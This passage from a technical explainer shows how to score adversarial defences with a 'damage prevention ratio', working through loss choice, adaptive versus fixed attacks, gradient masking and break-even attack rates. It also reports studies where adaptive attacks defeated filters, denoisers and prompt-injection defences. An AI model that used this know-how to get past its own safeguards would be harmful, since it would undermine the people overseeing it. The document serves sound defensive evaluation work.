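Losses of that size can dominate an average. Suppose an attack hits 20 inputs, each with a clean loss of 0.1. It raises the loss to 1.6 on 19 of them and to 60 on the last, and the model gets all 20 wrong. The total loss goes from 2.0 to 90.4, and more than two-thirds of the damage comes from one input. The table compares a defence that repairs only that input with a defence that repairs the other 19.

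| What the defence repairs | DPR by cross-entropy | DPR by cross-entropy, capped at 5 | DPR by 0–1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one extreme input | 68% | 15% | 5% |
| The other 19 inputs | 32% | 85% | 95% |

The middle column uses clipping, which replaces any loss above a cap with the cap. A cap of 5 treats every probability below 0.7% as 0.7%. The extreme input then counts for about three times as much as each of the others, instead of 40 times.

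Clipping discards information. With a cap of 5, a defence that reduced the loss on the extreme input from 60 to 6 would appear to have no effect on that input. The choice of cap also affects the result, so an evaluator should set the cap before seeing how the defences perform, and publish it. Some caps are accidental. Software that replaces probabilities below 10⁻⁷ with 10⁻⁷, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, caps cross-entropy at 16.1.

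A cap won't change the losses for defence B, which are all below 5. An evaluation based on cross-entropy may need both clipping to handle extreme inputs and calibration to handle temperature.

### Predictions of a quantity

When a model predicts a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, the usual losses are absolute error and squared error. Neither has an upper limit unless the quantity itself does. An error of 9 degrees counts 9 times as much as an error of 1 degree under absolute error, and 81 times as much under squared error. Squared error therefore favours a defence that prevents the largest errors.

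Suppose four forecasts are each off by 1 degree, and an attack increases each error to 9 degrees. One defence reduces all four errors to 4 degrees. Another returns three of them to 1 degree and leaves the last at 9. By absolute error, the first defence prevents 62.5% of the damage and the second prevents 75%. By squared error, the first prevents 81% and the second still prevents 75%, so the first now ranks higher.

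Many papers report the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Taking the root can't change which defence does better on a given test, but it does change the DPR. Arce and colleagues also attacked a model that predicts wine ratings. Their most damaging attack raised its root mean squared error from 0.75 to 22.47, and conventional adversarial training brought it down to 8.60, still more than eleven times its clean level. That is a DPR of 64%, or about 85% if the three figures are squared first. The model's negative log-likelihood, the counterpart of cross-entropy for predicted quantities, rose from 1.16 to 316.88 without the defence and was 30.91 with it, which makes the DPR 91%.

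### Costs and returns in control tasks

For a robot or another system that acts over time, the loss is usually the penalty for a run, or the return (the total reward) with its sign reversed. It measures whatever the designer chose to score, and it is bounded if each step's reward is bounded and runs have a time limit.

The weights in that score can affect the DPR more than the defence does. The parcel robot's defence had a DPR of 75% when every failed task counted the same. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, 20 fail without an attack, all because of dropped parcels. Under attack, all 100 fail, 90 because of drops and 10 because of collisions with a colleague. With the defence, 40 fail under attack, 32 because of drops and 8 because of collisions. If a drop has a weight of 1 and a collision has a weight of 50, the three losses are 20, 590 and 432. The DPR is then 158/570, or 28%, because the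 defence prevents most of the drops but few of the collisions. Graded harm scores for language models need the same kind of weights.

Adding the same number of points to every run's total doesn't change the fraction of lost points that a defence recovers, but adding a point at every step can, because longer runs gain more points. Suppose a walking robot earns 50 points in a clean run of 100 steps, 10 points when an attack makes it fall after 20 steps, and 20 points when a defence keeps it upright for 60. The defence recovers 10 of the 40 lost points, or 25%. With one extra point per step, the totals become 150, 30 and 80, and the same defence recovers 50 of the 120 lost points, or 42%.

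## Choosing the attack to measure it under

The parcel robot's defence has a damage prevention ratio of 75% because the robot fails 40% of its tasks when it is attacked with the defence in place. The 40% was measured under a fixed attack designed for the undefended robot. Suppose the defence is a filter that smooths the camera image, and the attacker gets a copy of it. The attacker then searches, within the same budget, for image changes that survive the filter, and the robot fails 90% of its tasks.

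| Attack on the defended robot | L_0 | L_A | L_D | DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 / 0.80 = 75% |
| Adaptive | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 / 0.80 = 12.5% |

Both rows use the same filter. It stops most of an attack designed for a robot without a filter, but very little of an attack designed for a robot with a filter.

Real defences can lose this much too. *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression* (Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal, 2021) puts a denoiser, a network trained to remove an attacker's changes, in front of a classifier of small colour photographs. Without the denoiser, the classifier was right on 90.44% of clean photographs and 39.47% of those attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps in whichever direction raises the loss while staying within the budget. With the denoiser, accuracy was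 85.92% under the fixed attack and 57% under an attack optimised through the denoiser. The DPR calculated from these accuracies falls from 91% to 34%.

With another attack, Carlini–Wagner, the DPR falls from 97% to 1%. But that attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake. The changes that defeated the denoiser may therefore have been larger than those that defeated the classifier alone, which makes the PGD figures the fairer comparison.

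### Which attacker to assume

The 75% has some value. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) concede in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* that real attackers are unlikely to know everything about a model, so fixed attacks have some relevance to security. But a defender can't count on attackers staying ignorant.

Current practice goes back to the 2019 guidance of Carlini and colleagues, who borrow from cryptography the assumption that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a single random vector that the defence adds to every output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.

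The guidance followed a series of broken defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues recount that a 2017 study bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial inputs, and a 2018 study broke seven of the nine defences it examined. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask anyone who proposes a defence to act as an attacker and try every attack they think might beat it. Standard attacks with default settings aren't enough, because researchers tuned those settings on older defences. Testing only with the attack used in adversarial training is also risky, since the model may have learned to resist only that attack.

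A random defence needs to be measured under an attack that takes the randomness into account. Mahfuz and colleagues suggest picking one of four defences, or none, at random. On pictures of clothes, a PGD attack aimed at all five options at once left an average accuracy of 79.35%, which gives a DPR of 67%. But an attack aimed only at the undefended classifier did almost as much damage, leaving 79.41%. This suggests that the joint attack was far from the strongest possible, and that 67% is too high.

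### Why the measured ratio is an upper bound

Let L_D* be the highest loss that any attack within the budget can cause in the defended system. An evaluator who tries some of these attacks measures a loss L_D that is at most L_D*. If L_A stays fixed, a lower L_D makes the numerator larger:

(L_A − L_D) / (L_A − L_0) ≥ (L_A − L_D*) / (L_A − L_0)

The measured ratio is therefore an upper bound on the ratio under the strongest allowed attack. Each percentage point by which the measurement underestimates L_D adds 1 / (L_A − L_0) percentage points to the ratio. That is 1.25 points for the parcel robot, and would be 5 points if the attack had caused damage of only 0.20.

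A proof can give a lower bound on the DPR. If the robot's maker could prove that no attack within the budget makes the defended robot fail more than 95% of its tasks, the DPR would be at least (1.00 − 0.95) / 0.80, or 6.25%. The adaptive attack has already shown that the DPR is at most 12.5%. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are possible, but in 2019 the available methods could guarantee only a little robustness, and only for the inputs the evaluator checked.

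### Why a harsher baseline raises the score

L_A also comes from an attack, so it can be too low as well. The effect on the ratio follows from differentiating it with respect to L_A, with L_D and L_0 held fixed:

d(DPR)/dL_A = ((L_A − L_0) − (L_A − L_D)) / (L_A − L_0)² = (L_D − L_0) / (L_A − L_0)²

This is positive whenever L_D is above L_0, that is, when the defence leaves some of the damage in place. Using a harsher attack only on the undefended system then raises the score, even though the defended system does no better.

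Suppose an evaluator measures L_D = 0.40 for the parcel robot but tests the undefended robot with a weak attack, under which it fails only 60% of its tasks. The DPR is then 0.20 / 0.40, or 50%. Switching to the attack that makes the undefended robot fail every task raises the DPR to 75%. The DPR is most sensitive to L_A when the attack on the undefended robot is weak. At L_A = 0.60, one more percentage point of undefended failures adds about 1.25 points to the DPR, but at L_A = 1.00 it adds only about 0.31.

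Weak attacks on the two systems therefore push the ratio in opposite directions, so if both attacks are weak, the ratio is no longer a bound. The robot's DPR is 12.5% under the strongest attacks, but weak attacks could put it at 75% (L_A = 0.60, L_D = 0.30) or 5% (L_A = 0.60, L_D = 0.58). A fixed attack usually makes the defence look better than it is.

### What has to match

Running the same altered inputs through both systems gives a misleading DPR. A fixed attack makes the defence look better than it is, and inputs altered to beat the defence make it look worse. When Mahfuz and colleagues optimised PGD against the denoiser, the classifier's accuracy on the altered photographs was 57% with the denoiser and 86.73% without it. Those accuracies give a DPR of (57 − 86.73) / (90.44 − 86.73), or about −800%.

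Both systems should face an attacker with the same goal, budget and range of methods, and with full knowledge of the target. The attacker should then optimise the attack against each system separately. The attacker in the original link-prediction study already adapts in this way, because he moves after the analyst.

Giving both attacks equal computing time can still overstate how much damage the defence prevents. Suppose that after 10 steps of an attack the undefended robot fails every task and the defended robot fails 40%, and that after 1,000 steps the defended robot fails 90%. Stopping both attacks at 10 steps makes the share of damage prevented 75% instead of 12.5%. The evaluator should run each attack until more steps stop increasing the damage. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often, and point out that few realistic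 attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. If limited computing resources force a cap on steps, the evaluator should apply it to both systems and publish it.

When there are several attacks, the evaluator should compute both L_A and L_D by taking the highest loss for each input and then averaging over the inputs. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on inputs 1 to 4 out of ten, and another fools it on inputs 3 to 6. Each has a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each input succeeds on 60%.

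### Gradient masking

Most strong attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which measures how the loss changes as each pixel changes. Some defences hide the gradient without removing the weakness it helps attackers find. This is called gradient masking.

Suppose a classifier takes one brightness value between 0 and 1 and gives the wrong answer if the value is 0.5 or more. The clean value is 0.42, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.1. The loss rises smoothly with brightness, so the attacker follows the slope up to 0.52 and succeeds. A defence then rounds the brightness to the nearest 0.1. Values near 0.42 all round to 0.4, so the loss is flat there and an attack that follows the slope fails. But 0.52 still works, because it rounds to 0.5. An evaluator who uses only the slope-following attack therefore measures a DPR of 100% when the true value is 0%.

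This can happen by accident. The film-review classifier described earlier hid its weaknesses by being almost 100% confident in every answer. Image compression, which rounds values, and random changes to the input can have a similar effect. An attacker can often get past the rounding by calculating the slope as if that step weren't there, and past the randomness by averaging the slope over many random draws.

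Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that can reveal a masked gradient or another fault in the attack:

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Compare a many-step attack with a one-step attack | The one-step attack does more damage |
| Increase the attack budget | The success rate falls, or stays below 100% with no limit at all |
| Run an attack that uses the model's answers but not its gradient | It succeeds where the gradient attack failed |
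| Build an attack on a similar model and replay it | It does better than attacking the defended model directly |
| Try at least 10,000 random changes to each input | They find mistakes that the attack missed |

If an attacker may change every pixel by half of the brightness scale, they can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If an evaluation reports higher accuracy than that, its attack is broken. Passing every such check doesn't prove that a defence works, though. Attacks that ignore the gradient often fail against randomised models because of limitations in the attacks themselves.

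*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and colleagues, 2020) tested nine image defences against attackers who couldn't see inside the model. The adaptive attackers had between 1% and 100% of the original training images, depending on the test. They sent these images to the defended system, trained their own copy of it on its answers, and attacked the copy. The numerator of the DPR, which is the gain in accuracy under attack over having no defence, was less than 25 percentage points for seven of the nine defences.

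Carlini and colleagues say that robustness to attackers with full access guarantees robustness to attackers with less, while Mahmood and colleagues argue that it doesn't. The two claims are compatible because the first holds for the best possible attack and the second for the attacks an evaluator actually runs. An attacker with full access can ignore the extra information, so the best attack with full access is at least as strong as the best attack with less. But an evaluator who runs only gradient attacks may miss that attack.

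### Adaptive attacks on graph defences

Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defences for graph neural networks and chose seven to test before running any experiments. They built a fixed attack against an ordinary network and replayed it on each defence, then designed an adaptive attack for each one. They tuned the ordinary network's settings as well as the defences' settings, which made the baseline fair.

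The adaptive attacks lowered the defences' robustness scores, which summarise accuracy over a range of budgets, by an average of 40%. This is a relative drop, so it doesn't translate directly into points of DPR. When the attacker tried to cause as many mistakes as possible across the whole test set, almost half of the defences did worse than the ordinary network, so their DPR would be negative if calculated from error rates.

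Several of these defences rely on a property shared by the links that earlier attacks added. One removes links between nodes with very different features. An attacker who knows this adds only links that the filter will let through, and the researchers produced a first working attack in about half an hour. They needed three days to attack another defence, which simplifies the network's structure before using it. Under that attack, the defence's accuracy fell below 24% when the attacker could change just 2% of the links.

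GNNGuard was one of the seven. Its rough ratio of 77% in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues was measured under Nettack, which chooses its changes using a simplified version of an ordinary network, so an attack better adapted to GNNGuard could well lower the ratio.

Attacks built for one defence can also work against others, so Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a quick first test for new defences. A defence that fails the test isn't robust, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is, because in 15 of 16 comparisons the most damaging attack was the one built for the defence being tested.

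### The ARB4WM benchmark

ARB4WM, a 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, measures the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks on robot controllers. It tests four versions of Dreamer, a controller that learns a model of its surroundings from camera images and uses it to choose actions. The 20 simulated tasks include robot-arm jobs, such as pressing a button, and tasks that require balance and movement. The attacker has full access to the controller and may change each pixel by a limited amount.

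The five attacks target different parts of the controller, and each has a one-step and a ten-step version. One makes promising situations look bad to the controller, and another makes it less decisive. Across the 80 pairs of controller and task, the first was the most damaging in 32 cases, the second in 28, and one of the other three in the remaining 20. An evaluator who ran only the first attack would have underestimated L_A in the other 48 cases, or 60%.

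Random noise would have been a far worse choice. It did much less damage than the first attack on the robot-arm tasks, where the most robust controller had an average success rate of 87% under noise and 50% under the attack.

The benchmark also shows that two evaluations with the same pixel limit can involve very different amounts of damage, because the attacker's budget includes how many frames it can alter. On four of the movement tasks, the same controller averaged 58% of the maximum score when the attacker could alter every camera frame, 77% with every second frame and 94% with every fourth.

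For defences, Zhang and colleagues report an adaptive gap, which is the average recovery under fixed attacks minus the average recovery under adaptive ones. In a single setting, L_A and L_0 are the same for both, so

gap = (L_D under the adaptive attack − L_D under the fixed attack) / (L_A − L_0)

For the parcel robot, the gap is (0.90 − 0.40) / 0.80, or 62.5 percentage points. In the benchmark, image compression and median filtering had larger gaps than added noise because an attacker can predict how they will change an image. But noise had a small gap mainly because its recovery was low to begin with. A defence whose recovery falls from 5% to 0% has a much smaller gap than one whose recovery falls from 70% to 40%, but it is still the worse defence.

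Recovery also varied across the eight tasks used to test defences. It was highest for sliding a plate, perhaps because the plate and its target are still easy to see in a smoothed image, and lowest for balancing a pole on a cart, where smoothing can blur the thin pole that the controller has to track.

Even the adaptive recovery scores may be too high, since the longest attacks took only ten steps. According to Carlini and colleagues, attacks on image classifiers can need hundreds of steps before they stop improving.

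### Adaptive attacks on language-model defences

The same problem has returned with defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 such defences with adaptive attacks. Success rates were above 90% against most of them, although the rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. If attacks always succeeded without a defence, and the harm never happened without an attack, a success rate above 90% would mean a DPR below 10%.

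*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap for defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. On one model, the highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. To limit the cost, the study ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the rates don't show how often attacks would succeed in ordinary use.

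A fixed attack can also be too weak to provide a baseline. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection defences, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so every defence looked excellent. Using an adaptive attack for L_D alone would distort the DPR even more, so the undefended model has to face an adaptive attack too. For example, if the adaptive attack succeeded 10% of the time against a defence, and L_0 were zero, the DPR would be (0.3 − 10) / 0.3, or about −3,200%.

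In a few cases, mostly with weak defences, *AutoDojo*'s adaptive attack succeeded less often than the fixed one, so the evaluator should run both and keep the more damaging result.

Many published figures still come from fixed attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that developers of one class of defences for AI agents still rely mostly on attacks written before the defence existed, and that the field has no standard adaptive test. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured all of its figures against attackers who knew the defence they faced, and identified the one defence that it lacked the resources to attack adaptively. An evaluator who can't run an adaptive attack can still publish a DPR if L_A comes from a strong attack and the figure is labelled as an upper bound.

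## Choosing what the prevented loss is divided by

The percentage of damage a defence "prevents" can be calculated with several formulas, which can give very different answers for the same test runs. Suppose the parcel robot's defence now blurs some labels, so the defended robot fails 30% of its tasks when nobody attacks. The other failure rates are the same as before, so the four losses are L_0 = 0.20, L_A = 1.00, L_D = 0.40 and L_D0 = 0.30.

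| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute reduction | L_A − L_D | 0.60 |
| Reduction as a share of all attacked loss | (L_A − L_D) / L_A | 60% |
| Damage prevention ratio | (L_A − L_D) / (L_A − L_0) | 75% |
| Reduction in each system's own attack-induced loss | 1 − (L_D − L_D0) / (L_A − L_0) | 87.5% |
| Degradation ratio, without and with the defence | L_A / L_0 and L_D / L_0 | 5.0 falling to 2.0 |

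A seller could truthfully advertise 60%, 75% or 87.5%.

An operator can use the absolute reduction to see how many failures the defence avoids, which is 60 per 100 attacked runs. But the reduction also depends on how much damage the attack did. A defence that undid all of a 0.10 rise in the failure rate would have the same absolute reduction, 0.10, as one that undid an eighth of the parcel robot's damage.

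Dividing by L_A counts failures that the attack didn't cause. The robot fails 20% of its tasks without an attack, so a perfect defence would score only 80%. On a harder job with a clean failure rate of 60%, it would score 40%. Chen and colleagues list a measure of this type, the average defense rate, which uses attack success rates as the losses. Their formula divides the success rate with the defence by the rate without it, then subtracts 1. A defence that cuts the rate from 100% to 40% therefore scores −60%. Better defences score lower, although Chen and colleagues write that a higher value is better.

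The degradation ratio is very sensitive to the clean loss when that loss is small. If the robot's maker halved the clean failure rate to 10% and the robot still failed just as often under attack, the ratios would double to 10 and 4. If the clean loss is zero, the ratio is undefined. A reader who has both ratios can still work out the DPR, which is (5.0 − 2.0) / (5.0 − 1), or 75%. The drone-scheduling study, *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms*, reports one result both ways, as a fall in the ratio from 3.13 to 2.33 and as a 37.5% cut in the excess cost.

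Dividing by L_A or L_0 also requires a loss with a meaningful zero. Adding 1 to all of the robot's losses would leave the DPR at 75%, but it would cut the 60% to 30% and the degradation ratios to 1.67 and 1.17. These two measures therefore suit failure counts or money, but not a reward total with an arbitrary zero point.

### Comparing each system with itself

The 87.5% figure comes from comparing each robot with its own clean performance. The attack adds 0.80 to the undefended robot's loss and only 0.10 to the defended robot's, which is seven-eighths less. We can call this the own-baseline reduction. It differs from the DPR by exactly one term:

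1 − (L_D − L_D0) / (L_A − L_0) = (L_A − L_D) / (L_A − L_0) + (L_D0 − L_0) / (L_A − L_0)

The last term is the clean cost, L_D0 − L_0, as a share of the attack-induced loss. For the robot it is 0.10 / 0.80, or 12.5%, so

DPR = own-baseline reduction − clean cost share = 87.5% − 12.5% = 75%

With L_D fixed, the own-baseline reduction therefore rises as the defended system's clean performance gets worse. An extreme example is a defence that unplugs the robot's camera. The robot fails every task whether or not anyone attacks, so an attack adds nothing to its loss. This defence has an own-baseline reduction of 100%, a clean cost share of 100% and a DPR of 0%.

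Other measures that use a system's own baseline have the same weakness. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) divides a model's accuracy under attack by its own clean accuracy, and warns that an untrained model giving random answers would get a perfect score of 1. The paper therefore compares only models with similar clean accuracies.

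*Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) studies attacks that alter a model's stored parameters. It calculates attack success rates on the inputs that each defended model gets right without an attack. If the defended parcel robot completes 70 of 100 tasks without an attack and 60 of those 70 under attack, the success rate is 10/70, or 14%. This is a reasonable way to measure what an attack does to a particular model. But a defence can lower the rate by making the model fail on vulnerable inputs even without an attack, so the reader also needs the clean accuracy, which the paper reports separately.

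### A defence that starts out worse

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* reports all four measurements for three defences of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. The defences, SLADE, TeCoA and FARE, each retrain the part of the model that processes the image. On questions about objects, an attack that could change each pixel by up to 4/255 cut the undefended model's accuracy from 85.73% to 70.02%, a damage of 15.71 percentage points. The last three columns of the table below are calculated from the study's accuracies.

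| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Own-baseline reduction | Clean cost share | DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLADE | 85.63% | 76.55% | 42.2% | 0.6% | 41.6% |
| TeCoA | 74.55% | 73.43% | 92.9% | 71.2% | 21.7% |
| FARE | 78.77% | 76.92% | 88.2% | 44.3% | 43.9% |

TeCoA's accuracy fell only 1.12 points under the attack, so its own-baseline reduction is the highest of the three. But it was 11 points less accurate than the undefended model before the attack, and its DPR is the lowest.

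The contrast is greater under a second attack, which limited the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. Under this attack, the undefended model answered 79.09% of the object questions correctly and TeCoA answered 72.77%. Switching to TeCoA would have lowered accuracy both with and without the attack. The DPR is −95%, but the own-baseline reduction is still 73%.

### The normalised residual gap

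The same study scores defences with a different formula, the normalised residual gap:

(Acc_0 − Acc_D) / Acc_0

Here Acc_0 is the undefended model's clean accuracy and Acc_D is the defended model's accuracy under attack. The result is the share of the original accuracy that is still missing. The text describes it as a fraction of "each model's clean performance", but the published figures all divide by the undefended model's accuracy, which is the better choice. If TeCoA were measured against its own clean accuracy, its gap on object questions would be 1.5%, the smallest of the three, instead of 14.35%, the largest.

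The residual gap leaves out L_A, so it doesn't measure how much of the damage a defence repaired. This affects one of the study's main conclusions, that the defences recover a smaller proportion of performance on questions about relations, such as whether a biscuit is to the left of a banana, than on questions about objects. The study bases this on the residual gap, which was larger on relations for all three defences. Dividing the prevented loss by the damage gives the opposite result.

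| | Residual gap, objects | Residual gap, relations | DPR, objects | DPR, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.32% | 37.38% | – | – |
| SLADE | 10.71% | 16.01% | 41.6% | 57.2% |
| TeCoA | 14.35% | 21.51% | 21.7% | 42.5% |
| FARE | 10.28% | 16.59% | 43.9% | 55.6% |

The attack did about twice as much relative damage to answers about relations. Each defence repaired a larger share of that damage, but more damage still remained. The study is right that relational reasoning is still the weaker point under attack, but that doesn't mean the defences do less for it.

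The "no defence" row lets readers calculate the DPR from the residual gaps. The DPR is 1 minus the ratio of the gap with the defence to the gap without it. For TeCoA on objects, that is 1 − 14.35 / 18.32, or 21.7%. A paper that publishes residual gaps can make this calculation possible by adding that one row.

### Published names for these formulas

Zhang and colleagues' "defense recovery" for robot controllers is the DPR written with scores. Several papers on other subjects use the same formula. In *Toward Trustworthy AI* (2026), an attacker interferes with a program that picks a small summary of a dataset. A classifier then learns from the summary, and "recovery" is the share of the lost accuracy that a defence restores. The test samples stay clean, so any change in accuracy comes from the summary.

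*Thought Purity* (2025), on backdoor attacks against models that reason step by step, calls the ratio the "cure rate". That name can make a weak model sound better than it is. In one test, a Llama model answered 38.67% of questions correctly without the attack and 0.67% with it. A cure rate of 100% would only bring the model back to 38.67%, so it would still get more than 61% of the questions wrong.

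*Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) uses two divisors. It measures performance with F1, which combines the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. It divides the drop in F1 caused by an attack by the clean F1 (the score without an attack) to get degradation, and divides the F1 that a defence regains by that drop to get recovery. If F1 is 0.80 without an attack, 0.60 with one and 0.70 under attack with a defence, the degradation is 25% and the recovery is 50%. The recovery can't be subtracted from the degradation because it is a percentage of the drop, equal to only 12.5% of the clean F1.

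| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery score, cure rate | (score_D − score_A) / (score_0 − score_A) | How much of the attack's damage does the defence undo? |
| Normalised residual gap | (Acc_0 − Acc_D) / Acc_0 | How much of the original accuracy is still missing under attack? |
| Performance degradation | (F1_0 − F1_A) / F1_0 | How much performance does the attack remove when there is no defence? |
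| Attacked accuracy over own clean accuracy | Acc_D / Acc_D0 | How much of its own clean accuracy does the defended model keep? |

### Weighing the clean cost when attacks are rare

None of these formulas takes account of how often attacks happen. Let p be the probability that a run is attacked. The average loss is (1 − p)L_0 + pL_A without the defence and (1 − p)L_D0 + pL_D with it. Subtracting the second from the first gives the expected gain from the defence:

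gain = p(L_A − L_D) − (1 − p)(L_D0 − L_0)

For the parcel robot, this is 0.60p − 0.10(1 − p), or 0.70p − 0.10. The defence therefore reduces the total number of failures only if p is above 1/7, or about 14%. If attackers target 1% of runs, the defence prevents 6 failures and causes 99 in 1,000 runs.

Setting the gain to zero gives the break-even probability for any system:

p* = (L_D0 − L_0) / ((L_D0 − L_0) + (L_A − L_D))

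Dividing the top and bottom by the attack-induced loss turns this into the clean cost share divided by the own-baseline reduction. For the robot, that is 12.5 / 87.5, or 1/7 again. For object questions under the per-pixel attack, the break-even probability is 1.5% for SLADE, 50% for FARE and 77% for TeCoA. SLADE and FARE have nearly the same DPR, but FARE reduces the total number of mistakes only if attackers alter at least half of the images.

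Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues derived the same break-even formula for classifiers in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (2021). They applied it to a well-known adversarially trained model for small photographs. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the ordinary version. The adversarially trained model made fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 17% of the images were adversarial.

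In Samsinger and colleagues' analysis, an attacker with low costs attacks every input within reach, so the share of inputs that attackers can reach is the important number. They think this share could realistically be as low as 1%, in which case the defender may do better with the ordinary model even though the attacker never stops attacking.

The calculation assumes that a failure does the same harm whether or not an attacker caused it. Carlini and colleagues point out that this depends on the application. If attacks are very unlikely and the resulting errors do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be too much. But with 1% of runs attacked, the robot's defence would be worthwhile if a failure under attack did more than 16.5 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

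It also assumes that the defence doesn't change how often attacks happen. An attacker with substantial costs may give up once the success rate falls. If the robot's defence deterred every attack, the operator's expected loss would be L_D0 with the defence and L_0 + p(L_A − L_0) without it, so the break-even probability would be the clean cost share, 12.5%. That is only slightly below 14%, because the defence already prevents most of the damage when attacks occur.

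Many defences have a setting that trades clean performance against protection. For example, a detector that rejects suspicious inputs has a threshold, and Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting how clean accuracy falls as the threshold gets stricter. Suppose the robot's figures so far come from a strict setting, and a looser one gives L_D = 0.60 and L_D0 = 0.22.

| Setting | DPR | Break-even probability | Expected gain if 10% of runs are attacked |
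|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 75% | 14.3% | −0.030 |
| Loose | 50% | 4.8% | +0.022 |

An operator who chose by DPR would pick the strict setting, which is worse than having no defence at this attack rate. The strict setting is the better of the two only when attackers target more than about 29% of runs.

### Which undefended system to use

L_0 and L_A are easy to define when a defence is an add-on that the operator can switch off. An adversarially trained model is a separate model, so the evaluator must choose an ordinary model to compare it with. The drops in clean performance from Bunzel given earlier were measured against ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. *VanillaBench* also compares the defended models with the best ordinary model on a public leaderboard.

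The table shows the average drop in clean accuracy, in percentage points, for each reference and the break-even probability it implies. The break-even figures are based on the defended models' average accuracy under attack and the assumption that attacks always fool the ordinary model. This assumption is the most favourable to the defence, so the true break-even points could be higher. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

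| Benchmark and attack budget | Clean cost, similar architecture | Clean cost, best ordinary model | Break-even, similar architecture | Break-even, best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 4% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 7.6 | 12.0 | 12% | 18% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 8.5 | 17.9 | 15% | 28% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 17.5 | 29.5 | 35% | 48% |

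The choice of reference can change whether a defence appears to lose or gain accuracy on clean images. On the first benchmark, a version of MeanSparse classified 95.51% of clean images correctly, which is 0.17 percentage points above the reference for its architecture but 4 points below the best ordinary model.

A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of adversarial training should use a reference model with a similar architecture, although about half of Bunzel's matches are approximate because nobody had published a clean accuracy for the exact architecture. A buyer should use the ordinary model they would otherwise deploy. In either case, L_0 and L_A have to come from the same model, or the denominator of the DPR doesn't measure the damage to any real system.

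Bunzel doesn't combine clean and robust accuracy into one score, arguing that any such score hides information. A break-even probability also hides some, but it can be calculated without guessing how common attacks are, and buyers can compare it with their own estimate.

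## Small or negative damage, averages and error bars

The damage prevention ratio is most useful when the attack does a lot of damage. When the attack does very little, small measurement errors can move the ratio by hundreds of percentage points. If the attack lowers the loss, the ratio no longer means the same thing.

### When the attack lowers the loss

Subtracting the DPR from 1 gives

1 − DPR = (L_D − L_0) / (L_A − L_0)

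If L_A is above L_0, the denominator is positive, so the DPR is above 1 exactly when L_D is below L_0. Suppose instead that L_0 = 10, L_A = 9 and L_D = 9.5. The attack lowers the loss by 1, and the defence raises it by 0.5. The DPR is (9 − 9.5) / (9 − 10), or 50%, although there was no damage to prevent and the defence made the loss worse.

In every row of this table, L_0 is 10.

| L_A | L_D | DPR | What happened |
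|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 150% | The defended system beat the clean loss |
| 12 | 11 | 50% | The defence prevented half of the damage |
| 12 | 13 | −50% | The defence added to the damage |
| 9 | 11 | 200% | The defence turned a gain into a loss |
| 9 | 9.5 | 50% | The defence threw away half of the gain |
| 9 | 8 | −100% | The defence doubled the gain |

In the last three rows, a higher ratio means a worse defence. If L_A equals L_0, the ratio is undefined.

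Zhou and colleagues write that a larger ratio means a more effective defence, and that the ratio can exceed 1 because "theoretically the attacks may decrease the defender's loss". This is right if the attack does damage without the defence and lowers the loss below L_0 with the defence, but if the attack also lowers the loss without the defence, a ratio above 1 means that the defended system does worse than with no attack. In the earlier shopkeeper example, where the attack helps the analyst, blocking the deletion would undo her gain and still give a DPR of 100%. The published ratios avoid this problem because they come from the setting where the attack did the most damage.

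A ratio above 1 can also come from a defence that improves the system whether or not anyone attacks. If retraining the parcel robot cut its failure rate to 15% both with and without the attack, the DPR would be 0.85 / 0.80, or 106%. The defended clean loss, L_D0, would show that some of the reduction was ordinary improvement.

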